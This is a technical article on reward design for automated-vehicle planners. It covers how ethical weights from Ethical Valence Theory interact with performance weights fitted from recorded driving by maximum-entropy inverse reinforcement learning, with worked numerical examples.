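# Fitting the ethical and performance weights of a driving reward together

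## The driving reward and its two kinds of parameters

An automated vehicle can plan its movements by giving each possible manoeuvre a score, called the reward, and choosing the one that scores best. The reward is usually a sum of terms. Some concern performance, such as progress along the route, position in the lane and time of arrival. Others concern the people around the vehicle, and in some designs each of these has a weight that sets how much, for example, a cyclist's safety counts against the passengers' safety. The planner compares only totals, so the effect of each weight depends on the others. Engineers may raise the weight on cyclists' safety for ethical reasons, later raise the weight on progress because the vehicle is driving too slowly in traffic, and find that it passes cyclists as closely as it did before either change. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and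 colleagues, 2023) describes this risk and proposes fitting the ethical weights first, then fitting the performance weights in iteration with them.

The reward they had in mind goes back to a planner in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020). The planner was built as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a sequence of actions when the result of each action is partly random.

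### The vehicle as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has five components. In this planner, the state consists of the position of the midpoint of the vehicle's rear axle and the vehicle's heading, speed and steering angle. An action pairs one of three accelerations (brake, hold speed, speed up) with one of five rates of change of the steering angle, ranging from 40 degrees per second in one direction to 40 in the other, which makes fifteen actions. The transition probability is the chance that an action leads to a particular next state. Here an action has its intended result with probability 0.8 and the result of each neighbouring steering action with probability 0.1. At the ends of the steering range, where there is only one neighbour, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward R assigns a number to each transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the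 weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value.

The planner's output is a policy, a rule that assigns one action to every state. To find it, the planner computes a value for each state from Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward of the best action available there plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The computation repeats this step over all states until the values converge, and the policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state. De Moura and colleagues computed each policy over a two-second horizon and used one second of it for control.

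The state does not include other road users. A prediction made outside the process supplies their movements, which enter it only through the reward. In ordinary driving, any protection the planner gives a pedestrian must therefore come from the terms and weights of R.

### The reward of 2020

For a transition without a collision the reward has a performance part and a consequence part:

R = s_perf + s_conseq

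The performance part is a weighted sum of three features, that is, measured quantities of the vehicle's situation:

s_perf = w_lat · q_lat + w_dir · Δθ + w_eta · q_eta

The feature q_lat represents the lateral distance from the planned path, Δθ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and that path, and q_eta represents the estimated time of arrival. When the vehicle stands still, a fixed cost c_eta replaces the whole expression. (A cost in this literature is simply a negative reward.)

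The consequence part adds a traffic-code cost and a proximity cost, s_conseq = s_traf + s_prox. The first comes from a short list of if-then rules: one cost for exceeding the speed limit, another for entering the opposite lane, a third for driving on the pavement. The second applies when a road user is about to come inside a margin around the vehicle, a strip along each side and a zone in front that includes the braking distance. Within that margin, braking in a straight line may no longer be enough to avoid a collision. The formula is

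s_prox = c_st + w_v · [Δv_proj(t+1) − Δv_proj(t)]

where c_st is a fixed cost for the road user's presence inside the margin, and Δv_proj is the relative speed of the vehicle and the road user along the line between them, negative when they converge and positive when they separate. The bracket is the change in that relative speed from one step to the next. Take c_st = −10 and w_v = 1 for illustration. A manoeuvre that moves the relative speed from −2 to −5 metres per second, so that the two close faster, costs −13; one that moves it from −2 to +1 costs −7. The weight w_v thus governs how sharply the planner favours manoeuvres that open the gap. De Moura and colleagues put the traffic-code and proximity costs about a factor of ten apart, so that the planner would not trade a traffic violation against a possible collision.

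A transition that ends in a collision gets a fixed cost, c_col, instead of the reward described above. Evans and colleagues later wrote that the planner could not select a colliding action for its policy in normal driving but still included such actions when computing values. The cost was the same for every collision, so states near a crash became equally unattractive whether the other party was a lorry or a child.

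Weighted sums of this kind are still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety, goal completion, comfort and rule compliance among the priorities that reward terms reflect. The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds up nine terms with fixed coefficients, including 3.0 for collisions and 0.0038 for keeping to the centre of the lane. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead multiplies progress by factors for lane alignment, speed, comfort and similar qualities. None of these factors can fall below 0.1, so poor driving reduces the reward for progress but does not make it negative. A collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, replaces the whole return with −5. Progress and safety trade off differently in such a product, and what follows about weights applies to the sum.

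De Moura and colleagues set the parameters of the 2020 reward by hand. They calibrated w_lat, w_dir and w_eta so that the vehicle would reach its goal along the planned path, "disregarding other road users", and set the parameters of the proximity cost heuristically. Calibration on an empty road can show that a vehicle keeps its lane and arrives on time, but not how much progress it should give up for a pedestrian's sake. That balance depended on the values c_st and w_v happened to have.

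The simulations exposed some weaknesses, not all of them due to the weights. In one scenario, two pedestrians step into the road and the vehicle moves into the opposite lane to avoid them while a car approaches in that lane. When the oncoming car started 100 metres away, the vehicle got round the pedestrians and back into its lane. When the car started 80 metres away, the vehicle began the manoeuvre, ran out of safe options and hit the wall beyond the pavement. The fault lay in the planning horizon, because planning one step further ahead prevented the crash, though it raised the computation time from 60 to 802 seconds. The vehicle also made a small change of direction early in the path, which de Moura and colleagues called legal but pointless and discussed as a shortcoming of the hand-set weights.

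Other studies have had the same difficulty with hand-set weights. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several rewards of this type. One, with weights of 10 for collisions, 1 for speed, 2 for lane-keeping and 0.5 for steering, produced a vehicle that made progress but often oscillated in its lane. Another, in which the safety penalty dominated, produced comfortable but overly cautious driving. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), however, varying the reward weights had only a minor effect on the planner's benchmark performance, while removing whole terms noticeably reduced it. This result is reassuring about average driving but is weaker evidence about the rare moments when progress conflicts with someone's safety, because a benchmark average can hide a changed choice in a few scenes.

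None of these terms in the 2020 planner accounted for ethics. A separate procedure took over only when every available action would cause an accident.

### Claims, valences and a weight for each road user

The later change is based on the Ethical Valence Theory, which *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out at length. The theory starts from the premise that every road user, including passengers, has a claim on the vehicle's behaviour, above all a claim to safety. A person's claim is stronger the worse the injury they stand to suffer, so a pedestrian facing a car will usually have a stronger claim than the person inside it.

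The theory gives the claim a valence, which is a strength that depends on who the road user is and is meant to reflect what a society finds acceptable. Evans and colleagues illustrated this with a ranking by age and type of road user: pedestrians under 18 came first, then pedestrians over 65, then young and old vehicle passengers, then adult pedestrians, and finally adult passengers. This ranking would conflict with the position of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which rejected any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Such a rule leaves a ranking by type of road user, such as cyclist, pedestrian or car occupant, perhaps based on vulnerability.

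The third element is the moral profile, the decision rule that settles conflicts between claims. Under "risk-averse altruism", the vehicle protects the road user with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence becomes severe. Human designers choose the profile that the vehicle applies.

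In 2020 all of this was for dilemma cases, scenarios in which every available action leads to a collision. Three years later Evans and colleagues carried part of it over into the everyday reward. They kept the performance part and the traffic-code cost as they were and put a weight in front of each road user's proximity cost:

s_conseq = s_traf + Σ w_ETV,i · s_prox,i

The sum runs over all road users i near the vehicle. The same weight multiplies the collision cost, so a transition ending in a collision with road user i now has the reward w_ETV,i · c_col. Their reason was that the risk to others needs limits in all situations, including when nobody gets hurt.

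The weight w_ETV expresses how the valence of the vehicle's passengers compares with that of the other road user. It is smaller when the passengers' claim is more important and larger when the other person's is, in which case slowing down or keeping more distance becomes the better-scoring option. As an invented example, suppose that passing a cyclist without slowing gains 4 units of performance over holding back but adds a proximity penalty of −3. With w_ETV = 1, passing scores 1 higher than holding back, so the vehicle passes. With w_ETV = 2, the penalty doubles to −6 and passing scores 2 lower, so the vehicle waits. Evans and colleagues reported no simulation of the revised reward, so it is unknown how large the weights would have to be in practice.

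The weight w_ETV is a multiplier computed from the valences of the passengers and the other road user. Evans and colleagues left the form of the function that computes it open (it could be a set of constants, a polynomial or anything else) and proposed to fit it. In a footnote, they excluded the valences themselves from fitting because society has to define them, according to what its members find acceptable. An engineer who adjusts w_ETV to reproduce some required behaviour is therefore estimating how strongly a given social ranking should affect the vehicle's motion, not the ranking itself.

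The move from crashes to all driving fits a wider shift in the field. In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, Evans (2025) told an audience of engineers and regulators to stop talking about the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom to sacrifice when someone must die, arguing that the ethics of automated vehicles is about more than critical scenarios. A weight on proximity, for example, acts every time the vehicle overtakes a cyclist. The performance weights act at the same moments, so they can influence its effect.

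### Why a dilemma case leaves the reward

Evans and colleagues rejected using the same reward for dilemma cases, where every action ends in a collision. The planner could in principle use it to hit whoever has the smallest weighted cost, since w_ETV already multiplies the collision cost. But time of arrival, lane position and proximity are irrelevant when a collision is unavoidable. The collision branch of the reward is also too crude. Its c_col is a constant, so hitting a given pedestrian at 3 metres per second has the same cost as hitting them at 14.

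So the planner switches to another quantity, expected harm. The harm h to a road user in a given collision is the change in that person's velocity caused by the impact, multiplied by a vulnerability constant:

h = c_vul · ‖v_f − v_i‖

Here v_i is the velocity before the collision and v_f the velocity after it. For two vehicles, v_f follows from conservation of momentum. For a pedestrian, the model assumes that the person takes on the vehicle's velocity and the vehicle loses none, so the harm to its passengers is zero. Expected harm is the average over the possible outcomes of an action:

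h_exp(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s, a, s′)

Evans and colleagues (2020) work through an example in which a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second can swerve left into an oncoming car, go straight on into a pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The harm to its passengers would be 8.77, 0 and 15.80 respectively. If the vehicle tries to go straight on, it does so with probability 0.8 and swerves left or right with probability 0.1 each, so the expected harm to the passengers is 0.8 · 0 + 0.1 · 8.77 + 0.1 · 15.80 = 2.46. The expected harm to the pedestrian from the same action is 12.57.

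The next step depends on the profile. The researchers took thresholds for severe injury from accident studies, for example a velocity change of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal collision between vehicles. At 15 metres per second, all three options exceeded the thresholds. Risk-averse altruism then fell back on protecting the passengers, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian, who had the highest valence in the scene. At half that speed, hitting the wall no longer risked severe injury, and the same profile sent the vehicle into the wall. Threshold egoism gave the opposite result at each speed. A high valence therefore doesn't guarantee protection, since in this example the change in speed reversed the outcome while the valences stayed the same.

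Profiles are one way of turning expected harm into a choice. De Moura and colleagues had tried three others, without valences. A contractarian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, started from the action that spreads expected harm most evenly, then reduced the largest harm as far as possible without raising anyone else's. A utilitarian rule minimised total expected harm. An egalitarian rule also minimised a total, but first multiplied each person's expected harm by a variance to penalise unequal distributions. From the same simulated state, the three rules selected different actions, but the vehicle hit a pedestrian each time, at 4.0 metres per second under the contractarian rule, 3.1 under the utilitarian rule and 4.5 under the egalitarian rule. The egalitarian rule thus led to the fastest impact, and De Moura and colleagues conceded that another formula might express the egalitarian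 idea better.

In 2023 Evans and colleagues added valences to all three. The simplest is the utilitarian version, which selects the action that minimises Σ w_eth,i · h_exp,i(a), where the weight w_eth,i represents the valence of road user i. They suggested calibrating these weights on standard cases with agreed results, by searching for the range of values that best reproduces those results.

In a dilemma case, the reward still supplies the values in Bellman's equation, and the planner uses a different rule only at the last step, when it picks the action for that state. This is somewhat awkward, because Evans and colleagues proposed to use dilemma cases, where that rule determines the action, to fit w_ETV, a weight used to choose actions in ordinary driving.

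### Every parameter and where its value comes from

Most parameters are easy to classify. The weights on lane position, heading and arrival time are performance weights; Evans and colleagues counted them among the non-ethical parameters and proposed learning their values from recorded driving. The weight w_ETV is ethical. The parameters c_st, w_v and c_col are harder to classify, because they measure risk to people but are the same for everyone and don't include valence. The 2023 proposal does not explicitly assign them to either group. Their classification matters because w_ETV acts only by multiplying these three quantities, so a later fit that halves c_st and w_v also halves the effect of every ethical weight on proximity, even though the ethical weights themselves don't change.

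In the table, "fitted" refers to the 2023 proposal, which nobody had carried out when it appeared. "By hand" refers to the 2020 planner unless the entry gives another origin.

| Parameter | What it does | Kind | Origin of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_lat | Weight on lateral distance from the planned path | Performance | By hand in 2020; fitted in the 2023 proposal |
| w_dir | Weight on the angle between heading and path | Performance | By hand in 2020; fitted in the 2023 proposal |
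| w_eta | Weight on estimated time of arrival | Performance | By hand in 2020; fitted in the 2023 proposal |
| c_eta | Fixed cost of standing still | Performance | By hand |
| c_vel, c_oplane, c_sidewalk | Costs of speeding, entering the opposite lane, driving on the pavement | Traffic law; no link to a particular road user | By hand |
| c_st | Fixed cost of a road user inside the safety margin | Risk, equal for all road users | By hand |
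| w_v | Weight on the change in relative speed | Risk, equal for all road users | By hand |
| c_col | Fixed cost of a collision | Risk, equal for all road users until w_ETV multiplies it | By hand |
| w_ETV,i | Multiplies the proximity and collision costs for road user i | Ethical | Fitted, on selected dilemma cases |
| Valence | Strength added to a road user's claim to safety | Ethical | Society |
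| Moral profile | Rule for settling conflicts between claims in a dilemma case | Ethical | Human designers' choice |
| w_eth,i | Weight on the expected harm to road user i in a dilemma case | Ethical | Valences from society; numerical values from standard cases with agreed results |
| c_vul | Converts a change of velocity into harm | Ethical, in dilemma cases only | Injury statistics; equal to 1 in the 2020 simulation of the three rules |
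| Severity thresholds | Mark the velocity change at which a risk counts as severe | Ethical, in dilemma cases only | Injury statistics |
| γ | Discounts later rewards | Neither; part of the planning method | By hand |
| Transition probabilities | Chance that an action has its intended result | Neither; part of the vehicle model | By hand (0.8 and 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1) |

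## Estimating performance weights from recorded driving

Evans and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-set values of w_lat, w_dir and w_eta with values learned from recordings of people driving. The usual tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every weight is zero, all trajectories score the same, so whatever the driver did counts as optimal. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes this ambiguity as the main problem with a 2004 method that looked for weights under which the expert's driving outscored the alternatives.

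The maximum-entropy method, which dates from 2008, handles the ambiguity by treating driving as a partly random choice. It uses the most spread-out probability distribution over trajectories that matches the average features of the recorded driving, because this distribution adds the fewest assumptions. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the probability of a trajectory in this distribution grows exponentially with its reward.

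### How the fit works

Suppose a recording shows five seconds of a driver approaching a slower car. The engineer first generates candidate trajectories that the driver could have followed from the same starting point, then simulates each one and computes its features. To keep the arithmetic small, take three candidates and two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Speed | Lateral acceleration |
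|---|---|---|
| Slow down in the lane | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hold speed in the lane | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change lane | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and converts the resulting rewards into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(w · f_i) / Σ_j exp(w · f_j)

Here f_i is the list of features of candidate i, w is the list of weights, and the sum runs over all candidates. One extra unit of reward makes a candidate about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, with a deduction for large weights:

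J(w) = Σ log P(human choice) − λ‖w‖²

The sum covers all recorded scenes, and λ sets the size of the deduction. A computer climbs towards the maximum of J in small steps that follow the gradient:

∇J = Σ [ f_human − Σ_i P(i) · f_i ] − 2λw

The term f_human contains the features of the driver's actual behavior. The next term is the average of the candidates' features, using the probability that the current weights give each candidate. If the driver went faster than this average, the difference for speed is positive and the weight on speed rises. The last term pulls every weight towards zero, large weights more strongly, which helps prevent overfitting to a small set of recordings.

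In the example, both weights start at zero, so each candidate has a probability of one third, and the expected features are 0.7 for speed and 0.2 for lateral acceleration. The driver held speed in the lane, with features 0.8 and 0, which differ from the expected values by +0.1 and −0.2. After one step of size 1 (leaving out the deduction), these differences are the new weights, and the probability of the driver's choice rises from 33.3 to 35.0 per cent. If this were the only scene, the weights would keep growing in magnitude, because nothing in it counts against more speed or less lateral acceleration. Scenes in which the driver changed lane move the lateral weight back towards zero, and the weights stop changing when the two kinds of scene balance.

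Because the reward is linear in its weights, the problem is convex, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes. The search therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and the starting values do not matter.

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the reward by a factor β, the choice sharpness. The larger β is, the more reliably the driver takes the best-scoring trajectory. Only the product of β and the weights affects the probabilities, so recordings cannot separate the two, and the paper sets β to 1. Doubling every weight then leaves the ranking of the candidate trajectories unchanged and describes a more consistent driver with the same preferences. The driver's preferences are therefore expressed by the ratios between the fitted weights,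 since their common scale mostly reflects consistency. This becomes a problem when a fitted weight has to be used alongside an ethical weight from another source.

The result also depends on the candidate trajectories. If most of them are similar, they distort the average in the gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the feature space into bins and resampled until each bin held roughly the same number of trajectories.

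### Highway driving and the fixed collision weight

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to individual drivers. They used fifteen minutes of morning recordings from the NGSIM dataset, covering 640 metres of US Highway 101. For each driver they took 50 five-second segments, fitted the weights on 35 and tested them on the other 15. They generated about 30 candidates per segment by combining target speeds, up to 5 metres per second above or below the current one, with staying in the lane or moving left or right. Surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths unless a candidate brought the simulated vehicle too close, when a standard car-following model made them brake.

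The reward had eight features. Speed represented efficiency, while longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) represented comfort. Two risk features measured closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, one marked a collision, and one added up the braking that the manoeuvre forced on others. Huang and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the data, so that all ranged from 0 to 1. Otherwise, a feature with small values would need a large weight, and the deduction would be larger for that feature simply because of its scale. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and chose 0.01.

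For each segment, Huang and colleagues took the model's three most probable trajectories and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position after five seconds. On the test segments, the distance averaged over 100 drivers was 2.07 metres with weights fitted to the individual and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everybody. The error for a pair of conventional traffic models was 4.50 metres. With individual weights, the error on the training segments had been 1.57 metres, and they took the small increase on the test segments as a sign of robustness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a driver's whole passage lasted only 50 to 70 seconds. The 50 segments of five seconds each must therefore overlap, and a randomly chosen test segment will usually share several seconds with segments used for training.

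They learned seven of the eight weights and fixed the collision weight at −10, because this modelled the drivers more accurately than learning it did. They didn't explain further, but the gradient suggests a reason. Drivers in such recordings do not crash, so the collision entry in f_human is always 0. Some candidates do crash, and the model gives each of them a probability above zero, so the bracket in the gradient is always negative for the collision weight. The likelihood therefore keeps improving as the weight falls, and no finite value is best. Only the deduction for large weights stops the fall, so the learned value would depend on λ.

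The fitted collision weight depends strongly on λ. Suppose there are 35 scenes, each with two candidates that are identical except that one ends in a collision, and the driver always chooses the other. The same recordings then give a collision weight of about −3.8, −5.7 and −7.7 when λ is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the three values that Huang and colleagues tried. With a weight of −5.7, the model still gives the crash a 1 in 300 chance. A weight of −10 would reduce that to 1 in 22,000, which is probably closer to how people drive.

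Such recordings can show that drivers avoid collisions, and perhaps set a lower limit on how strongly, but they can't show how much progress drivers would give up to avoid one. The same problem applies to the parameter c_col in the reward of Evans and colleagues, so its value has to come from something other than normal driving. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by generating only collision-free candidate paths, so their fit provides no information about collisions.

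A weight for closeness to others is easier to fit than one for collision, because real drivers keep varying distances. The two risk features received finite weights, often among the largest for a given driver. In principle, recordings could also be used to estimate c_st and w_v, the parameters for road users inside the safety margin. The values would reflect the distances people habitually keep, including any habit of passing cyclists too closely.

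Huang and colleagues only needed their reward to rank ready-made five-second candidates, and they left open whether it would work as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. This matters for the 2023 proposal because de Moura and colleagues' planner builds its policy from single steps with Bellman's equation. Weights from a fit like Huang's might produce different driving there, so it would be safer to fit them with the planner that will use them.

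### City driving

Two years later, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, moved to city streets, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They first trained a neural network to predict how surrounding road users would respond to each candidate trajectory. They then kept the network fixed and fitted a linear cost function with seven features by maximum entropy, with 10,564 scenes for training and 2,246 for testing.

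This time they learned the weight on collisions along with the rest. This was presumably possible because the feature counted *predicted* overlaps between the vehicle and other road users. Predictions can be wrong, so the feature could be above zero even for a trajectory that a driver completed safely. The fitted weight would then partly reflect the predictor's errors.

With the learned linear cost, one of the three most probable candidates was the closest to the recorded trajectory in 69.88 per cent of the test scenes. A neural network that scored the candidates directly reached 68.61 per cent, so using a readable linear cost did not reduce accuracy by this measure. The learned weights also matched human driving clearly better than weights an expert had tuned by hand, and marginally better than weights from the older maximum-margin method. Some error remained even when Huang and colleagues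 supplied other road users' true future movements. They attributed it to the coarse set of candidates and to the linear cost, which cannot fully express how a driver evaluates a situation.

Both studies measured success by how closely the model's choice matched a recorded trajectory. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the vehicle never carried out that choice, so errors could not build up and nobody had to react to them. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and added that they had not examined safety-critical scenes such as an obstacle in the road or a complex intersection.

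The study used only the track of the vehicle that each scene labels as the self-driving car, because it contained no aggressive or unsafe driving. It also left out moments when that vehicle averaged less than 3 metres per second. This was meant to exclude stops such as waits at red lights, but a car that stops for pedestrians or crawls down a crowded street is just as slow. The filter therefore probably removed some of the scenes that best show how much progress a careful driver gives up for other people. None of the seven features gave pedestrians or cyclists a weight of their own. The score of 69.88 per cent is good evidence that the method recovers ordinary preferences about speed and comfort, but it provides very little evidence about the balance between progress and a particular person's safety.

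### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Engineers still do much of the tuning by hand. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, write that engineers typically tune planner weights offline by trial and error, then leave them fixed once the vehicle is on the road. The planner in *Driving is a Game* has a hand-set collision cost of −1.5, progress weight of 0.9 and comfort weight of 0.15.

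The linear maximum-entropy fit is still used where a planner chooses among a limited number of candidates. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses almost the same formulas as the 2020 study but adds the condition that no cost weight may be negative. Since a driver's real motion rarely coincides with any candidate, the fit treats the closest candidate as the driver's choice. *TreeIRL* (2025) combines inverse reinforcement learning with a tree search over possible manoeuvres. It also adds the closed-loop test that the earlier work lacked, in which the planner's actions determine what happens next. The test covered more than 7,000 scenarios from about 40 hours of driving in Las Vegas, but it was limited to following a lane and the car ahead, and the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the planner did.

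Other researchers have abandoned the linear form. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains a neural network to assign a cost to each position that the vehicle could reach. The network learns from expert driving, but collision risk and departures from the road also determine which positions should cost more, so it does not have to infer how bad a crash is from drivers who never crashed. However, no single number in the network corresponds to w_eta or to any other weight that an engineer could read or hold constant.

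Passengers can also supply the missing judgement. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), the planner's cost function changes during use in response to the passenger's preferences. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a language model to translate requests such as "I'm feeling dizzy" into whole numbers for six weights, including one on collision risk. A separate, very large penalty, which the language model cannot change, applies when the probability of a collision passes a threshold. In a simulated merge onto a main road, the researchers told the model there was no immediate collision risk, and the resulting weights led to a crash despite the penalty.

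The larger change is that many developers no longer estimate a reward from driving at all. They train a planner to imitate recordings, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a benchmark score as the reward. *NoRD* (2026) does this with the score of NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark:

score = NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

NC checks for at-fault collisions and DAC checks for leaving the drivable area. A zero in either makes the whole score zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. The benchmark's designers chose to give progress the same weight as time to collision. The formula has no weights that distinguish between kinds of road user.

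Developers adjust this reward to their needs. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward for a planner called Qwen-Drive raises the weight on progress from 5 to 6, lowers the weight on time to collision from 5 to 4, and keeps the third weight at 2. *CARE-Drive* (2026) adds a bonus for progress in a second round of training, but gives it only to trajectories that pass the checks on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision and comfort. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares four equal weights of 0.25 with weights of 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, tuned from the behaviour of the imitation-trained model. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner learns from comparisons between better and worse candidates, yet four hand-set numbers balance driving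 style against safety.

Zhu and colleagues examined what happens to behaviour when such a score becomes the target. The NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, but one trajectory in each pair travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. Their scores differed by 0.00002 on average. Trained planners showed the same gap between score and behaviour on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one version of the planner ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane-keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. This isn't inevitable, since NoRD improved on the score and both measures, though it started from a weaker baseline with more room to improve.

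Self-play, in which copies of one planner learn by driving among each other in simulation, needs no recorded choices either. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but draws random coefficients for each simulated vehicle and shows them to the planner, which learns a range of driving styles. Its developers then fix the coefficients at a "careful-driver" setting for use. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out that somebody still has to search for a good distribution of coefficients, and GigaFlow, which introduced the technique, trained for ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Changing the coefficients also can't make up for a term missing from the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners this way on the map of a real city and found that they exploited gaps in the reward at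 traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

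## How fitting performance weights can cancel an ethical weight

Weights learned from recorded driving must eventually be combined in one reward with ethical weights from another source. Evans and colleagues warned that the intended effect of an ethical constraint could be "invalidated by the accommodation of other non-ethical parameters", but they did not explain how. Fitting the performance weights can cancel the effect in several ways, most of which leave the value of the ethical weight unchanged.

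An ethical constraint, in this sense, requires the weights to be set so that the reward ranks a required choice first. The constraint still holds after a later fit if the reward still ranks that choice first, however much the individual weights have changed.

### A car behind a cyclist

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and can either wait or pass close. The reward has two features, progress and closeness to the cyclist:

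score = p · progress − e · closeness

Here p is a performance weight and e an ethical weight. In the 2023 reward, w_eta would play the part of p, and w_ETV multiplied by the proximity parameters would play the part of e. Waiting has a progress of 0.4 and a closeness of 0.1. Passing close has a progress of 1.0 and a closeness of 0.5. Suppose people have decided that the car must wait. Waiting scores higher if

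0.4p − 0.1e > 1.0p − 0.5e

which simplifies to e/p > 1.5. With e = 3 and p = 1, waiting scores 0.1 and passing scores −0.5, so the car waits.

The constraint thus concerns the trade-off ratio e/p. Doubling both weights does not change the car's choice, while doubling p alone lowers the ratio to exactly 1.5, where the two options tie. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) reports a similar result. Its model of how drivers interact at junctions without traffic lights was more sensitive to the relative proportions of its loss terms than to their absolute size.

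When a planner takes the best-scoring option, its choice depends only on the ratio of the weights. A maximum-entropy fit also depends on their absolute size, because it converts differences in score into probabilities. This mismatch is enough to break the constraint, even when the recordings contain no cyclists.

### Consistent drivers and the size of p

Suppose the engineers keep e at 3 and estimate p from recordings of an empty road. The drivers there had the same two levels of progress to choose from, 0.4 and 1.0, and 95 per cent of them took the faster option. The fit looks for the p that reproduces this percentage:

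0.6p = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, so p = 4.91

(This calculation and the ones below leave out the deduction for large weights unless they mention it.) The engineers then put the new p into the reward next to the old e:

| Option | Progress | Closeness | Score with p = 1, e = 3 | Score with p = 4.91, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Pass close | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 3.41 |

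The ratio has dropped from 3 to 0.61, and the car passes close to the cyclist, even though the recordings contained no information about how drivers treat cyclists. They showed only that drivers on an empty road nearly always prefer to go faster, and the fit could match this consistency only by increasing p.

The missing quantity is the choice sharpness β. Recordings can't be used to estimate it separately from the weights, so researchers usually set it to 1 when fitting. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists, and that this matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context. Combining fitted weights with an ethical weight from another source is one such context.

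To avoid the problem, the engineers can give sharpness its own parameter and hold e/p at 3:

choice score = β · (progress − 3 · closeness)

The same recordings now give 0.6β = 2.94, so β = 4.91 and the ratio does not change. In the planner, the engineers can drop β and use p = 1 and e = 3, or multiply both by 4.91 to get weights of 4.91 and 14.7, and the car waits with either pair.

This involves a judgement that the engineers cannot check against the data. The 95 per cent could mean that drivers are consistent, or that they care about progress even more than the ratio of 3 implies, and the two look identical on an empty road. The engineers attribute everything to consistency because the ratio came from an ethical requirement, and they do not want to revise it using recordings without cyclists.

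Research on learning from human feedback has the same difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers cannot identify sharpness, which this literature calls the rationality coefficient, without a calibration reward whose values they already know. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested such calibration in small simulated navigation tasks. They took four known rewards, collected five responses to each from a simulated person, and estimated the sharpness from those responses. When the simulated person chose erratically, the rewards inferred with this estimate were much better than those inferred with the usual default of 1, and about as good as those inferred with the true value.

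Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating sharpness does more damage than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side. Their advice applies to fits that infer the whole reward at once. It would be wrong for the cyclist example, where leaving the sharpness at 1 is an underestimate and, because e is fixed, only p can change to compensate.

Using a single sharpness for all situations is also an approximation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with an economic tradition in which people's choices look random because they respond to things the observer cannot see. There are few such things on an empty road, but there may be many behind a cyclist, such as a gap in the oncoming traffic or a wobble of the bicycle, so the features probably predict drivers' recorded choices less well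 there.

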